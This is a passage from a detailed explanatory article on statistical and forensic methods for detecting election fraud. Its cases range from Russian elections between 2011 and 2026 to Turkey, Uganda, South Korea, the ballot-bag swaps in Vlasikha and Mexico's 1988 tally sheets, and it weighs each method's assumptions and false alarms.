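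Differences between urban and rural areas could also create a tail, because small settlements in Russia tend to have higher turnout and more support for United Russia. Kobak and colleagues found that the correlation between turnout and the party's share was 0.68 across all polling stations in 2011 but 0.44 in urban areas alone, so the mix of urban and rural areas explains only part of the pattern. Turnout and support also had a statistically significant positive relationship within 46 percent of individual constituencies, and a significant negative one within only 3 percent.

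Moscow provides a stronger test, because it voted twice in three months. In December 2011, its polling stations formed two clusters, at about 50 and 70 percent turnout, and United Russia did much better where turnout was high. Large protests against fraud followed, and volunteers closely watched the presidential election in March 2012. This time the stations formed a single cluster, and Vladimir Putin did slightly worse where turnout was high. The comparison isn't perfect, because Putin and his party do not have exactly the same voters. But closer observation would easily explain the change, and it is hard to see why the habits of reluctant supporters would reverse in three months.

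When an employer orders staff to vote for the ruling party, their votes raise turnout and the party's share just as stuffed ballots do, even though the ballots come from real voters and are counted correctly. Kobak and colleagues therefore describe the excess as votes that may come from ballot stuffing, miscounting or involuntary voting.

### The State Duma elections of 2021 and 2026

Russia elected its State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 18–20 September 2026. United Russia received 58 percent of the party-list vote, according to preliminary results. Using Shpilkin's method, Khairutdinov (2026) estimated that the party's real share was no more than 35 percent and that about 18.4 million of its 30 million paper votes were anomalous. The analysis appeared in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, written with Rina Nikolaeva for the investigative outlet IStories.

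Khairutdinov treated polling stations with turnout between 20 and 29 percent, where United Russia's share did not yet rise with turnout, as the honest core. As of 21 September, the data covered 94 percent of the count but lacked complete returns from the Leningrad and Smolensk regions, Bashkortostan (3 million voters), and the occupied parts of Ukraine other than Crimea. The calculation also left out Moscow and the electronic votes from 32 other regions.

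The estimates of 35 percent and 18.4 million votes are the same finding in two forms. If United Russia's 30 million votes were 58 percent of the total, the other parties had about 21.7 million. Subtracting 18.4 million leaves United Russia with 11.6 million, which is 35 percent of the remaining votes. The estimated excess depends heavily on the party's share in the core. If its true national support were 40 percent, the same calculation would give an excess of about 15.5 million.

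The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated 34 percent using the same method and the same official returns. The close match therefore shows that the arithmetic is reproducible but adds little evidence that the assumptions are right. Shukshin reports that estimates of the false votes range from 9 million to 18 million because the data were incomplete and analysts used different methods. Khairutdinov's figure is at the top of this range. It may be too high because using one turnout range for the whole country makes no allowance for regions where the party is really more popular. A single national cloud gives a higher figure for 2011 for the same reason.

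Leonid Volkov, of the opposition's Anti-Corruption Foundation, makes a more basic criticism. According to Meduza, he argues that the method works when there is a clear core of honest stations and relatively few dishonest ones. A separate analysis by Meduza (2026) compares the fingerprints of several elections, including 82,124 precincts from 2026, about 85 percent of that year's total. The core was still visible in 2026, but it was much smaller and thinner than in 2021, and the tail had become so dense that it formed several clusters of its own.

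In 2021, most precincts were still in the core. In *2021 State Duma elections*, Shpilkin (2021) analysed 96,840 polling stations and located the centre of the core with a procedure that disregards the outlying half of the data. He put turnout there at 38 percent and United Russia's share between 31 and 33 percent. The official figures were 52 percent turnout and nearly 50 percent of the vote, according to RFE/RL's *Researcher Says Raw Voting Data Points To Massive Fraud*. If the whole country had voted like the core, about half of the party's 28 million votes would be excess. The Moscow Times (2025) describes an analysis of video recordings from 3,505 polling stations, which suggested that there could have been as many as 17.1 million stuffed ballots.

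If the core reflects real opinion, United Russia's support rose by about five percentage points between 2021 and 2026, while its official result rose by about eight. But the core contained far fewer precincts in 2026, and they may not have been typical of the country. The evidence that the official result was badly inflated is much stronger than the evidence that the true figure was 35 percent rather than, say, 30 or 40.

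### The 2024 presidential election

Official results gave Putin 87.28 percent of the vote in the 2024 presidential election, on a turnout of 77.44 percent. When Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) plotted the returns, it could barely identify a cluster of honest results. Nearly all of Putin's votes fell in the part of the plot where his share rose with turnout.

The newspaper first estimated that 31.6 million votes were false, but lowered its estimate to 22 million after leaving out Moscow. About 71 percent of Moscow's voters had voted online, so turnout on paper was low and the city formed a separate cloud. This probably explains why the estimate changed so much. Shpilkin's method treats low-turnout precincts as honest, so including Moscow would have made its voters the standard for the whole country. Putin was less popular there, so more of his votes elsewhere would have looked false.

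Even the lower estimate leaves Putin's true share uncertain. Paper ballots gave him 64.7 million of 74.5 million votes. If the 22 million false votes were all stuffed ballots, subtracting them leaves him with 42.7 million of 52.5 million, or 81 percent. If officials instead took them all from other candidates, the total stays at 74.5 million and his share is 57 percent. Novaya Gazeta Europe gives both figures and concludes that it could not accurately determine the result.

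The problem is worse where officials made up the whole return. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that in the city of Stary Oskol, turnout after one day of voting was 47 percent at all 136 polling stations. Golos, a Russian election-monitoring group, infers from the returns that officials had targets for the final results of more than 70 percent turnout and more than 85 percent of the vote for Putin. If precinct officials write down such figures without regard to the ballots, the reported votes for the losing candidates are false too, and the analyst has no genuine data from which to calculate α.

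Some regions still had an honest core in 2024, though the national plot no longer showed a clear one. In the Bryansk region, Golos found one group of precincts with turnout around 55 percent, which it considers honestly counted, and another with turnout around 82 percent. Vladislav Davankov, whom many saw as the closest to an anti-war candidate, did relatively well in the first group but consistently placed below the Communist candidate in the second. Regional plots can reveal fraud that the national plot obscures, but the honest precincts may not be typical of Russia.

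### Votes without precinct returns

All this work depends on the authorities publishing each precinct's turnout and votes in a usable form. In 2021, Russia's Central Election Commission apparently scrambled the results on its website, so that anyone who copied the numbers got strange characters. This delayed Shpilkin and other analysts, but they found a way around it.

Electronic voting is a more serious obstacle. Moscow introduced its system in 2019. By the autumn 2024 elections, more than 95 percent of the city's voters were using it, according to Riddle, an online publication about Russia. This was mainly because even people at polling stations voted on a terminal unless they had requested a paper ballot in advance.

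In the September 2026 election, about 80 percent of Moscow's votes were electronic, and the authorities published these results without a breakdown by polling station. Detecting a fingerprint requires many separate returns, and a citywide total is only one. If someone added half a million votes to that total, analysts would have no tail to find and no honest core to compare it with. In RFE/RL's report on the 2021 election, Shpilkin says that nobody can investigate a million votes "piled up in one heap". Khairutdinov reports that an earlier IStories investigation found ways to tamper with results in the national election software, including by uploading unverified electronic votes. Fraud was therefore possible, but nobody can tell from the published returns whether it happened.

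Moscow's paper votes have precinct returns, but they are a poor guide to the electronic votes because people who ask for paper may differ from those who don't. Large-scale ballot stuffing at polling stations would also have been harder to hide in 2024, because so many Muscovites had already voted online that it would have pushed turnout above 100 percent. Shukshin examined 73 changes to the city's published results in 2026 and found no ballot stuffing. Officials had switched votes from one party to another, which leaves turnout unchanged.

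## Models that estimate how much fraud occurred

Shpilkin's method starts from the real returns and subtracts the votes that look excessive. In other methods, the analyst simulates an honest election, adds a specified kind of fraud, and looks for the amount of fraud that makes the simulation most like the real returns. This estimates how many precincts had fraud and, in some versions, how many votes were false.

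### The Klimek model

Much of this work builds on *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (2012), by Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues. They collected detailed returns from eleven countries, including Russia, Uganda and Switzerland, and began with a simple measure called the logarithmic vote rate:

ν = log((N − W)/W)

The measure ν is ln((N − W)/W), where N is the number of registered voters in a precinct or small district and W is the number of votes for the winner. With 1,000 registered voters, ν is 0 if the winner gets 500 votes, 0.85 for 300 votes and −2.2 for 900. In most countries the values of ν roughly follow a normal curve, but in Russia and Uganda they clearly don't. However, the size of this difference depended on the size of the units, so Klimek and colleagues couldn't rely on it as a sign of fraud. ν is also undefined when every registered voter chooses the winner,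 which excluded 324 Russian units from 2012 that were among the most suspicious.

They therefore built a model that simulates the election unit by unit. For each real unit, it keeps the number of registered voters and draws an honest turnout, a, from one normal curve and an honest vote share, v, from another. They centre each curve on the most common value in the real returns, because fraud in some units raises the average but has less effect on the peak. They estimate each curve's spread from the units below the peak, where stuffed ballots are less likely to have distorted it.

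The model then adds two kinds of fraud. Incremental fraud happens in a fraction f_i of units, where the winner gains a moderate number of votes. Extreme fraud happens in a fraction f_e, where the winner gets nearly everything. The same formula gives the winner's votes in both cases:

W = N × [av + x(1 − a) + x^α(1 − v)a]

The first term in the brackets is the honest vote. The second adds ballots on behalf of a fraction x of the people who stayed at home, and the third takes a fraction x^α of the other parties' votes. For extreme fraud, x is usually above 0.85. The table applies the formula, with α = 2, to the example from the previous section, a precinct with 1,000 registered voters, 40 percent turnout and 30 percent support for the ruling party:

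| | Ballots added | Votes switched | Turnout | Ruling party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | 0 | 0 | 40% | 30% |
| Incremental fraud, x = 0.2 | 120 | 11 | 52% | 48% |
| Extreme fraud, x = 0.95 | 570 | 253 | 97% | 97% |

The exponent α sets the balance between the two methods of cheating. Because x is below 1, x^α is smaller than x when α is above 1, so stuffing dominates. When α is below 1, switching dominates.

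To fit the model, Klimek and colleagues tried every value of f_i and f_e from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and every value of α from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1. For each combination, they compared how often each vote share occurred in the simulation and in the real returns, and they kept the combination with the smallest squared differences. They repeated the search 100 times, since every simulation involves chance, and averaged the results:

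| Election | Incremental fraud (f_i) | Extreme fraud (f_e) | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia 2003 | 0.31 | 0.009 | 2.5 |
| Russia 2007 | 0.64 | 0.038 | 2.2 |
| Russia 2011 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 2.3 |
| Russia 2012 | 0.39 | 0.021 | 1.5 |
| Uganda | 0.49 | 0.011 | 0.31 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 0 | – |

For Russia in 2011, the best fit has incremental fraud in 64 percent of units. A unit counts towards f_i whether someone added five ballots or five hundred, so this is not the percentage of votes that were false. The values of α also suggest that the methods of cheating differed between Russia and Uganda. If x is 0.2, the model transfers about 2 percent of the other parties' votes to the winner with Russia's 2011 value of α, and about 61 percent with Uganda's.

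The standard deviation of the 0.64 estimate is only 0.01, but it measures how much the best fit varied between repetitions of the search. It does not account for the possibility that honest Russian returns would not follow two independent normal curves.

Klimek and colleagues put more weight on another stability test, in which they merged Russia's polling stations into larger and larger areas, ending with about 85 regions, and refitted the model each time. Even at the regional level, f_i was more than ten standard deviations above zero and f_e at least two. Uganda's results were similarly stable, and no other country showed such deviations at any level. So small polling stations don't explain the pattern. But real political differences between regions would also remain after merging, so the test can't distinguish them from fraud.

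### Regional divisions and mobilised voters

Honest voting can produce part of the pattern, as it did in Canada and Finland. Canada's fingerprint has two clusters. About 50 percent of eligible voters chose the winning Conservatives in one, and about 10 percent did in the other. The party won 16.5 percent of the vote in Quebec but more than 40 percent in eight of the other twelve provinces and territories. This split distorts the logarithmic vote rate. But turnout was similar in both clusters, whereas ballot stuffing for the Conservatives would have raised it in the cluster where they did well. The model's estimates of fraud were close to zero.

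Finland is a harder case because the campaign affected turnout. The True Finns, a populist party, ran a radical campaign that mobilised voters fairly evenly across the country, except around Helsinki, where the winning National Coalition Party did much better than elsewhere. The main cluster of the fingerprint spread in two directions. The effect on turnout was smaller than in Russia or Uganda, and here too the model found almost no fraud. A stronger campaign by a ruling party, concentrated in its best areas, could look much more like ballot stuffing.

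Klimek and colleagues accept that such differences may affect f_i but argue that they cannot explain extreme fraud. This seems right for Russia in 2011, where United Russia won 100 percent of the vote in roughly 3,000 units with nearly full turnout. A few barracks or remote villages might report such results honestly, but these units had more than two million voters. The estimate of extreme fraud is therefore much better evidence of cheating than the larger estimate of incremental fraud.

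### Turkey in 2017, 2018 and 2023

Turkey had no cluster near 100 percent, so the case for fraud there depends on the estimate of incremental fraud. Observers had reported unstamped ballots and police interference, but in 2018 they assessed only 121 of more than 150,000 polling stations. In *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018*, Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues (2018) used the model to test whether such problems could have been widespread. They fitted it to the whole fingerprint, this time using turnout as well as vote share.

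*Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* later repeated the exercise. The two sets of estimates are:

| Vote | Stations with signs of stuffing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 referendum | 11.4% | 2.8 points |
| 2018 presidential election | 14.8% | 4.5 points |
| 2018 parliamentary election | 8.7% | 4.6 points |
| 2023 presidential election, first round | 2.4% | 1.9 points |
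| 2023 presidential election, second round | 1.9% | 1.7 points |

The 2017 estimate matters most, because voters approved the new presidential system by only 51.4 percent to 48.6, a lead of 1.38 million votes. The analysis covered 153,701 stations, and 11.4 percent of them is about 17,500. Switching around 40 votes at each would have created the whole lead. This is possible, since the average station had 304 valid votes, and the fitted α of 0.3 suggests more switching than stuffing.

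A separate test for intimidation produced a similar warning sign. It compares each station's turnout and "Yes" share with the averages in its district, then checks whether small stations are higher on both than large ones. The reasoning is that local bosses can identify opponents more easily at small stations, and observers visit them less often. In 2017, the gap for the smallest stations was larger than in a reference set of 21 trusted elections. If voters at small stations had voted like those at large ones, "Yes" would not have won. However, the test does not account for differences within a district, which can contain both a town and conservative villages.

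Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the irregularities might have been just large enough to change the result, but stress that this does not prove fraud. They found no consistent evidence of invented numbers. Last digits were evenly distributed, and by their estimate only 0.03 percent of stations had suspiciously round vote shares. The second digits of the 2017 "Yes" counts deviated strongly from Benford's law, which they considered highly irregular, but accurate results can deviate from that law too.

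Their estimates also depend on choices about the data. The 2023 study re-estimated the share of suspicious stations in the 2018 election at 8.5 percent instead of 14.8, a difference larger than the standard deviation of the original estimate. The later study left out ballot boxes with turnout or vote shares of 25 percent or less, which may account for the change.

Neither 2023 estimate is statistically significant. The study suggests that the opposition may have guarded the ballot boxes better, or that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had easier ways to win. In 2022, a court banned one possible rival, Istanbul's mayor Ekrem İmamoğlu, from politics, although the ban had not taken effect by the election. An election can therefore have a lower estimate of ballot stuffing without being any fairer.

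The study also compared the two rounds ballot box by ballot box. In 475 of 191,873 boxes, the swing to Erdoğan was more than 14.5 percentage points above the usual swing. All 38 districts with significantly more such boxes than expected were in the east or south-east. If swings to Erdoğan had been no larger than those to his opponent, he would have had about 342,000 fewer votes, or 0.64 percent of the total, well below his 4.36-point winning margin. The calculation assumes that honest swings are symmetrical, but they could be asymmetrical without any fraud if a candidate lost real support in one part of the country between rounds.

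### Eforensics

Mebane and colleagues turned the Klimek model into a more flexible statistical tool called eforensics. The description in *Developments in Positive Empirical Models of Election Frauds* (Ferrari, McAlister and Mebane, 2018) sorts precincts into the same three groups: no fraud, incremental fraud and extreme fraud. It divides false votes into manufactured votes, which the count credits to people who didn't vote, and stolen votes, which voters cast for someone else. In the more general version, the two have separate fractions, m and s:

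W/N = av + m(1 − a) + s(1 − v)a

The returns show each precinct's turnout and vote share, but not its group or the values of a, v, m and s. Eforensics estimates these by Bayesian methods. The analyst gives a range of plausible values for each unknown, and a computer draws many combinations, favouring those that fit the returns. The spread of the draws provides a margin of error. An early version always gave a small probability of fraud, even if none had occurred. Ferrari and colleagues developed a version that can drop either kind of fraud from the model.

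The other main addition is covariates, which are facts about a precinct or its voters that affect the expected result. With a covariate for Quebec, for example, the model would predict fewer Conservative votes there and could explain the difference without fraud. But a covariate for a province could also hide fraud that was equally common throughout it.

Mebane applied eforensics to Uganda's 2011 presidential election, with a separate baseline for each province. Of 23,827 polling stations, the model classified 3,921 as incrementally fraudulent and 447 as extremely fraudulent. It estimated that about 313,000 votes were fraudulent, equal to 6 percent of the winner's total, and that roughly 225,000 of those were manufactured. The estimated rate of incremental fraud was 20 percent in 2011 and 23 percent in 2006, with a separate baseline for each district. Klimek and colleagues estimated a rate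 of 49 percent for Uganda. Even among closely related models, the estimated extent of fraud depends heavily on how the analyst describes an honest election.

To check whether the estimates track real fraud, Mebane compared them with decisions by courts and election authorities in France, Mexico and Uganda. In all three countries, places with more estimated fraud were more likely to have results annulled or complaints upheld. But the relationship can be weak. Mebane's figures for Uganda in 2006 imply that a station with no estimated fraudulent votes had about a 1.6 percent chance of a confirmed complaint, and one with 100 such votes had about a 2.4 percent chance. This is evidence that the model detects something, but the estimates would be a poor guide to which stations had fraud. Mebane also notes that the courts' decisions depended heavily on procedure.

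### When legitimate voting registers as fraud

Mebane warns that eforensics can misclassify strategic behaviour as fraud. The earlier precinct with 52 percent turnout and 48 percent support would have had the same return if a local campaign had persuaded 120 supporters to vote and won over 11 opponents. The model would count the 120 as manufactured votes and the 11 as stolen ones. *His model was built to detect voter fraud* (Walker and Huseman, 2026) quotes Mebane as writing that "nothing about the model per se" can separate fraud from strategic behaviour when they occur together.

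The political scientists Alvarez, Grimmer and Meredith tested how serious the problem is by running eforensics on simulated elections that contained no fraud. Walker and Huseman report that the model still estimated fraud at levels similar to Mebane's disputed estimate for Pennsylvania in 2024. Mebane called this "no surprise", because the simulations might have reproduced the effects of strong mobilisation or strategic voting. He may be right, but then a large estimate from eforensics is not, by itself, good evidence of fraud.

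In a 2020 paper, Mebane estimated that a significant share of the winning party's votes in South Korea might be fraudulent. The country's Supreme Court later found no evidence of misconduct, according to Votebeat's *A warning from Korea* (2026). The data appeared to be missing about 100,000 votes and one constituency, and Mebane eventually took the paper down because of its errors.

Better data would probably not have solved the problem. Kim (2026), in *Fraud Detection Without Specificity*, ran eforensics 228 times on Korean elections from 2002 to 2025 and on artificial elections without fraud. Each artificial election had about the same distributions of turnout and vote shares as a real one. The model classified between 5 and 31 percent of units in the artificial elections as fraudulent. Across 58 pairs, its estimates for the real and artificial elections had a correlation of 0.98.

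If fraud had distorted the real distributions, the artificial elections would also contain some of the distortion. The correlation therefore shows only that the model barely distinguished the real elections from simulations without fraud, not that the real elections were honest. But Kim also found that the largest estimates for real elections came from the presidential contests of 2002 to 2012, before any fraud allegations, rather than from the disputed 2020 election. This is hard to explain if eforensics measures fraud in South Korea.

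### Classifiers trained on simulated fraud

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples labelled honest or fraudulent, so it does not need a formula for fraud. Analysts rarely have enough real precincts that they can label correctly, so they create the examples themselves. They can start with returns they believe to be honest, add or move votes in some of them, and train the classifier to recognise the altered ones.

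Zhang, Alvarez and Levin (2019) used synthetic data in this way, with random forests, to look for anomalies in election returns. Mebane lists their method as an alternative to eforensics. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to a precinct. One tree might test whether turnout is above 80 percent and then whether the leading party's share is above 70 percent. The forest gives the precinct the label that most of the trees assign. It can detect combinations of features that simple formulas leave out, such as high turnout that is suspicious only where a party used to do badly.

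However, the labels come from the researchers' ideas about how people cheat. If all the simulated fraud adds ballots, the forest will learn to associate fraud with high turnout and may label a precinct with switched votes as honest. A standard classifier has to assign every precinct to one of the labels it learned, even if the fraud is of an unknown kind, so a high score on simulated test data is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new method.

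Fraud tactics can be hard to anticipate. In Mack and Stoetzer's experiment, some participants altered results at only a few large polling stations, and others swapped two parties' results. A researcher could add both tactics to the training data, but the next group might think of something else. A classifier whose honest examples come from quiet elections might also flag an honest precinct where a popular local candidate doubled the usual turnout.

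### What each method assumes about an honest election

| Method | What honest returns should look like | Who can gain from the fraud | Possible cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shpilkin's method | The ruling party's share does not rise with turnout | One party | Reluctant supporters vote in some places and stay at home in others |
| Klimek and colleagues | Turnout and vote share follow independent normal curves, each with one national peak | One party | Regions differ, or a campaign mobilises some of them |
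| Eforensics | Turnout and vote share are independent once the covariates are taken into account | One party | Local campaigning or strategic voting that the covariates miss |
| Trained classifier | Precincts resemble the honest examples | Anyone who gains in the simulated fraud | An honest election differs from the examples |

Mebane has suggested two questions to ask about any such method, according to the National Press Foundation's *Eforensics Researcher Explains Procedural vs. Realized Fraud*. The first is whether the analyst has adjusted for basic political variables. Eforensics can adjust for them, but the 2012 Klimek model does not. The second is whether the method can tell fraud from strategic behaviour and from lost votes, which people would have cast but didn't, for example because of voter suppression. Neither model can reliably tell fraud from strategic behaviour using the returns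 alone.

Uniform fraud is a problem for all of these methods. Suppose the ruling party's honest share is 48 percent, and officials in every precinct move three of every 100 ballots to it from other parties. The party wins with 51 percent, turnout does not change, and the cloud of points moves up by three percentage points without changing shape. Shpilkin's method would treat the new share as the honest core. The Klimek model would put its honest peak at 51 percent, and eforensics would estimate its baseline from the same altered returns. A classifier could detect the shift only with outside information about how these precincts should vote, such as earlier election results. Without such information, someone would have to recount the ballots to find the fraud.

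## Cases where independent evidence confirmed or corrected the statistics

To measure how well a fraud test works, analysts need elections whose true results are known. The true results of rigged elections are rarely known, because the people who changed the votes have good reasons to keep quiet, and the authorities who hold the ballots can destroy them or refuse a recount. Analysts have therefore tested most of their methods on simulated fraud, or on elections that people merely believe to be honest or dishonest.

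Confessions provide some independent evidence. After Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, the chairman of a Moscow precinct commission described how its members decided to give United Russia the 65 percent it wanted. According to The Moscow Times' *An Insider's Account of Vote Rigging for Putin*, one member objected but relented when the others gave his party, the Communists, a few dozen votes. The story fits the evidence that Russian officials aimed for round percentages, but contradicts Shpilkin's assumption that the losing parties' votes are genuine. However, the account is anonymous and covers only one precinct.

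The strongest evidence comes from records that the cheats did not control, such as observers' reports, videos of the count and signed copies of result sheets. Such records exist for only a few elections, and they do not always support the statistics.

### Observers in Moscow, 2011

Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues measured fraud in the same 2011 election with a field experiment, working with Citizen Observer, a Russian group that had trained more than 500 volunteers. FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* (2012) reports that the researchers listed the polling stations in each Moscow district by official number and chose every 25th, starting with the first. This produced 185 stations, and there were enough volunteers to cover 156 of them. The city had 3,164 ordinary stations. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), the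 organisers kept the choice secret from both officials and observers until the last possible moment.

Choosing every 25th station is not quite random, because the numbering could follow a hidden pattern. To check this, the researchers selected stations in a similar way from the 2007 election, when these observers were not present, and found no difference between the selected stations and the rest.

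In 2011, United Russia's vote share was 10.8 percentage points lower at polling stations with observers than at those without, and turnout was 6.5 points lower, as one would expect if observers had prevented some ballot stuffing. The researchers estimated that fraud gave the party at least 635,000 votes in Moscow.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that the observers prevented all fraud wherever they went. In fact, observers at 43 stations reported serious violations, and at another 38 they could not get a copy of the official result. Only 75 stations had no serious violations. One of the researchers gave early figures, with slightly different station counts, in a presentation (Zakharov (2012), in *2011 Russian legislative elections*):

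| | United Russia's share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 77 stations with no major violation | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| 41 stations with major violations | 43.1% | 60.1% |
| Official result for all Moscow | 46.5% | 61.4% |
| Exit poll by the pollster FOM | 27.5% | 50.3% |

If the clean stations were typical of Moscow, fraud added about 21 percentage points to United Russia's share, or 1.09 million votes. This estimate is less secure than the first because the clean stations were not a random sample and may have had fewer United Russia supporters to begin with. But the exit poll, which was independent of both officials and observers, was much closer to the results from the clean stations than to the official result. The higher estimate is therefore probably nearer the truth.

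Officials might have moved their cheating to stations without observers, which would exaggerate the difference. But the effect would be small, because only about 5 percent of stations had observers. Even if officials had made up for the entire 10.8 points at the other stations, they would have raised the party's share there by only about 0.6 points.

The experiment also supports using Shpilkin's method in Moscow. The method treats the lower of the city's two turnout clusters, at about 50 percent, as honest, and turnout at the clean stations averaged 50.6 percent. United Russia's vote share had two peaks among the stations without observers, at about 25 and 55 percent, but only the lower peak among the clean stations.

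More elaborate models did less well. In *Validation of the Finite Mixture Model Using Quasi-Experimental Data and Geography*, Kalinin tested a model that sorts precincts into the same three groups as eforensics. Its measure of incremental fraud was 0.045 lower at the stations with observers, as it should have been. But it was 0.11 higher at stations with ballot scanners than at similar stations with ordinary boxes, although United Russia's share was 19 points lower where there were scanners. If scanners reduced fraud, the measure should have been lower there too. A published reply, *On the likelyhood for finite mixture models and Kirill Kalinin's paper*, argues that the model's formula is incorrect and would produce meaningless estimates, though the software may have used a correct one.

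Observers had less effect elsewhere in Russia. *Election observer effects* (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson, 2016) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 cities in the same election and found small effects on turnout and United Russia's vote. An evaluation published by the American aid agency USAID (2022) found lower United Russia shares at stations that Golos observed, but little evidence that its observers could prevent ballot stuffing. These experiments measure only the fraud that observers prevent, so a small difference could mean either that there was little fraud or that officials committed it despite the observers.

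### Swapped ballots in Vlasikha, 2024

By 2024, it was easier for officials to cheat without observers seeing, because the three-day voting Russia introduced in 2020 left ballots in storage for two nights before the count. Podlazov and Makarov (2025), in *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, studied what happened to the stored ballots in Vlasikha, a closed town near Moscow that houses the headquarters of Russia's nuclear missile force.

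Vlasikha elected a 15-seat council on 6–8 September 2024. Each of its three districts had 11 candidates for five seats, and voters could mark up to five names. At the end of the first and second days, officials at the nine polling stations sealed the ballots in numbered security bags and locked them in a safe. Observers and candidates were present almost continuously during the day, but they could not legally stay overnight.

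Podlazov and Makarov compared photographs and videos of the bags taken before and after storage. At seven stations, the red sealing tape or the whole bag had changed. For example, the tape was narrower, or the digits of the serial number were further apart, although the number was the same. At station 219, the second bag had the same number as the first but different perforations and forged signatures. The researchers conclude that the factory made bags in identical pairs, and that someone used the spares to replace the ballots and reseal the bags.

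Makarov sat on the town's election commission, and much of the evidence came from Communist candidates who lost, so the investigators were not neutral. But more than 15 people took the pictures, and the physical differences between two bags with the same number do not depend on anyone's testimony.

Replacing ballots leaves turnout unchanged, so a plot of turnout against vote share would not show the usual tail. Podlazov and Makarov instead used observers' records of the order in which officials read out the ballots on the final day. If someone had put a stack of identical ballots in a bag, officials would have read out the same names repeatedly.

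Their first test looks for runs that are too long. Suppose that a share p of the n ballots include a vote for a candidate and a share q = 1 − p do not. If the ballots are in random order, the probability of a run of at least s votes in a row is at most:

α = [1 + q(n − s)] × pˢ

The formula adds up the chances of a run beginning at each possible point, which is either the first ballot or just after any ballot without a vote for the candidate. At station 220, one candidate had votes on 170 of 346 ballots, including 77 in a row. The probability of a run at least that long by chance is about 2 in 10²². At station 215, where the bags showed no tampering, a candidate with nearly the same support had a longest run of eight, and a run at least that long would occur by chance about half the time.

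Mixing the ballots before the count breaks up the long runs. The second test therefore counts all runs, both runs of votes for a candidate and runs of other ballots. Randomly ordered ballots should have about 1 + 2pq(n − 1) runs. At station 216, where officials deliberately mixed the ballots, one candidate should have had about 151 runs but had only 61. The mixing had shortened the longest run of votes to 33 but was not thorough enough to hide the stacks.

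In the table, a score of 4 means that the most suspicious result at the station had about a 1 in 10⁴ probability of arising by chance, allowing for the number of candidates tested:

| Station | Bags with visible tampering | Deliberate mixing | Score for long runs | Score for too few runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Both | Yes | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 213 | Second; no record of the first | No record | 2.3 | 4.5 |
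| 214 | Second; first unclear | No | 9.8 | 18.4 |
| 215 | Neither | No | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 216 | Both | Yes | 3.6 | 21.0 |
| 217 | Both | Yes | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 218 | Both | No | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| 219 | First; second unclear | No | 18.7 | 20.2 |
| 220 | Both unclear | No | 20.3 | 30.1 |

Station 217 shows how well mixing can hide fraud. Both of its bags had been resealed, but its scores were close to those of station 215, the honest one. Podlazov and Makarov detected the fraud only when they looked at each ballot as a whole and checked whether it had votes for all five leading candidates. At station 217, 175 of the 290 ballots did, and they still came in too few runs, with a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁵. At station 215, the same five names appeared together on only six of the 473 ballots. The combination was an odd choice for a loyal government supporter because it left out one United Russia candidate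 in favor of someone from another party.

With this extra test, the statistics and the photographs agree at eight stations, seven fraudulent and one honest. At station 220, the statistics indicate fraud but the photographs are inconclusive.

The agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed the tests after seeing the transcripts. They added the whole-ballot test when the others left doubt about station 217, then adjusted it because it missed station 212. They also had only one honest station, so they could not measure how often the tests give false alarms. These objections matter little for the five stations where the original tests gave probabilities below one in a billion, but more for the stations with mixed ballots.

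The follow-up paper *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2025) adds a measure that mixing cannot affect. It uses Shannon entropy, −Σ f log₂ f, to measure how varied the choices were, where f is the share of ballots marked in each of the 1,023 valid ways. Entropy is zero if every ballot is marked the same way. It was highest at station 215 and below 1 at station 218, where nearly all the ballots from the first two days appear to have been false. But voters who really agree also produce low entropy, so an analyst needs a comparable honest station to know what value is normal.

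The follow-up study also estimates the true result. At station 215, a candidate's popularity was related in a regular way to how often voters chose that candidate together with others. The study assumes the same pattern held at the other stations and removes identical ballots until their results fit it. In this reconstruction, the Communists win nine of the 15 seats and United Russia wins six, whereas officially the Communists won none. However, the third Communist seat in each district depends on a lead of only 31 to 40 votes over the next United Russia candidate. The evidence that the official result was false is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the Communists won a majority.

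The transcripts also showed that station 215's published results gave the pro-government candidates 41 more votes than officials had read out, so even the station with untouched bags had an inaccurate return.

None of this changed the outcome. The courts ruled the images and statistical conclusions inadmissible, and the authorities destroyed the bags and overnight surveillance videos. In the journal version, *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence*, the researchers warn that "any such test can be passed with relatively little effort". They think cheats rarely make the effort because they are careless and do not expect punishment.

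### Altered tally sheets in Mexico, 1988

People can also commit fraud after an honest count by changing the numbers on the tally sheet, the form that records a polling station's results. In Mexico's disputed 1988 presidential election, the governing party's candidate, Carlos Salinas, officially won just over half the vote. The authorities later destroyed the ballots, but images of more than 50,000 tally sheets are available.

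Cantú (2019), in *The Fingerprints of Fraud: Evidence from Mexico's 1988 Presidential Election*, examined the tally sheets with a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise visual patterns from labelled examples. The examples were sheets with and without altered numbers. They included unaltered sheets that gave every vote to one candidate, so the program had to detect changes in the writing rather than classify any lopsided result as fraudulent.

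The network found blatant alterations on about a third of the sheets. Cantú reports that they were more common at polling stations where the opposition was not present. One would expect this if an opposition representative could object to a change or keep a record of the original figures.

The images can reveal changes that a digit test would miss. If an official turns 73 votes into 173 by adding a stroke, the last digit is still 3, but the stroke may be visible on the paper. But if an official fills in a clean sheet with false numbers, there is no alteration to find. The share of altered sheets also doesn't show what share of votes were false, so the study cannot establish who really won.

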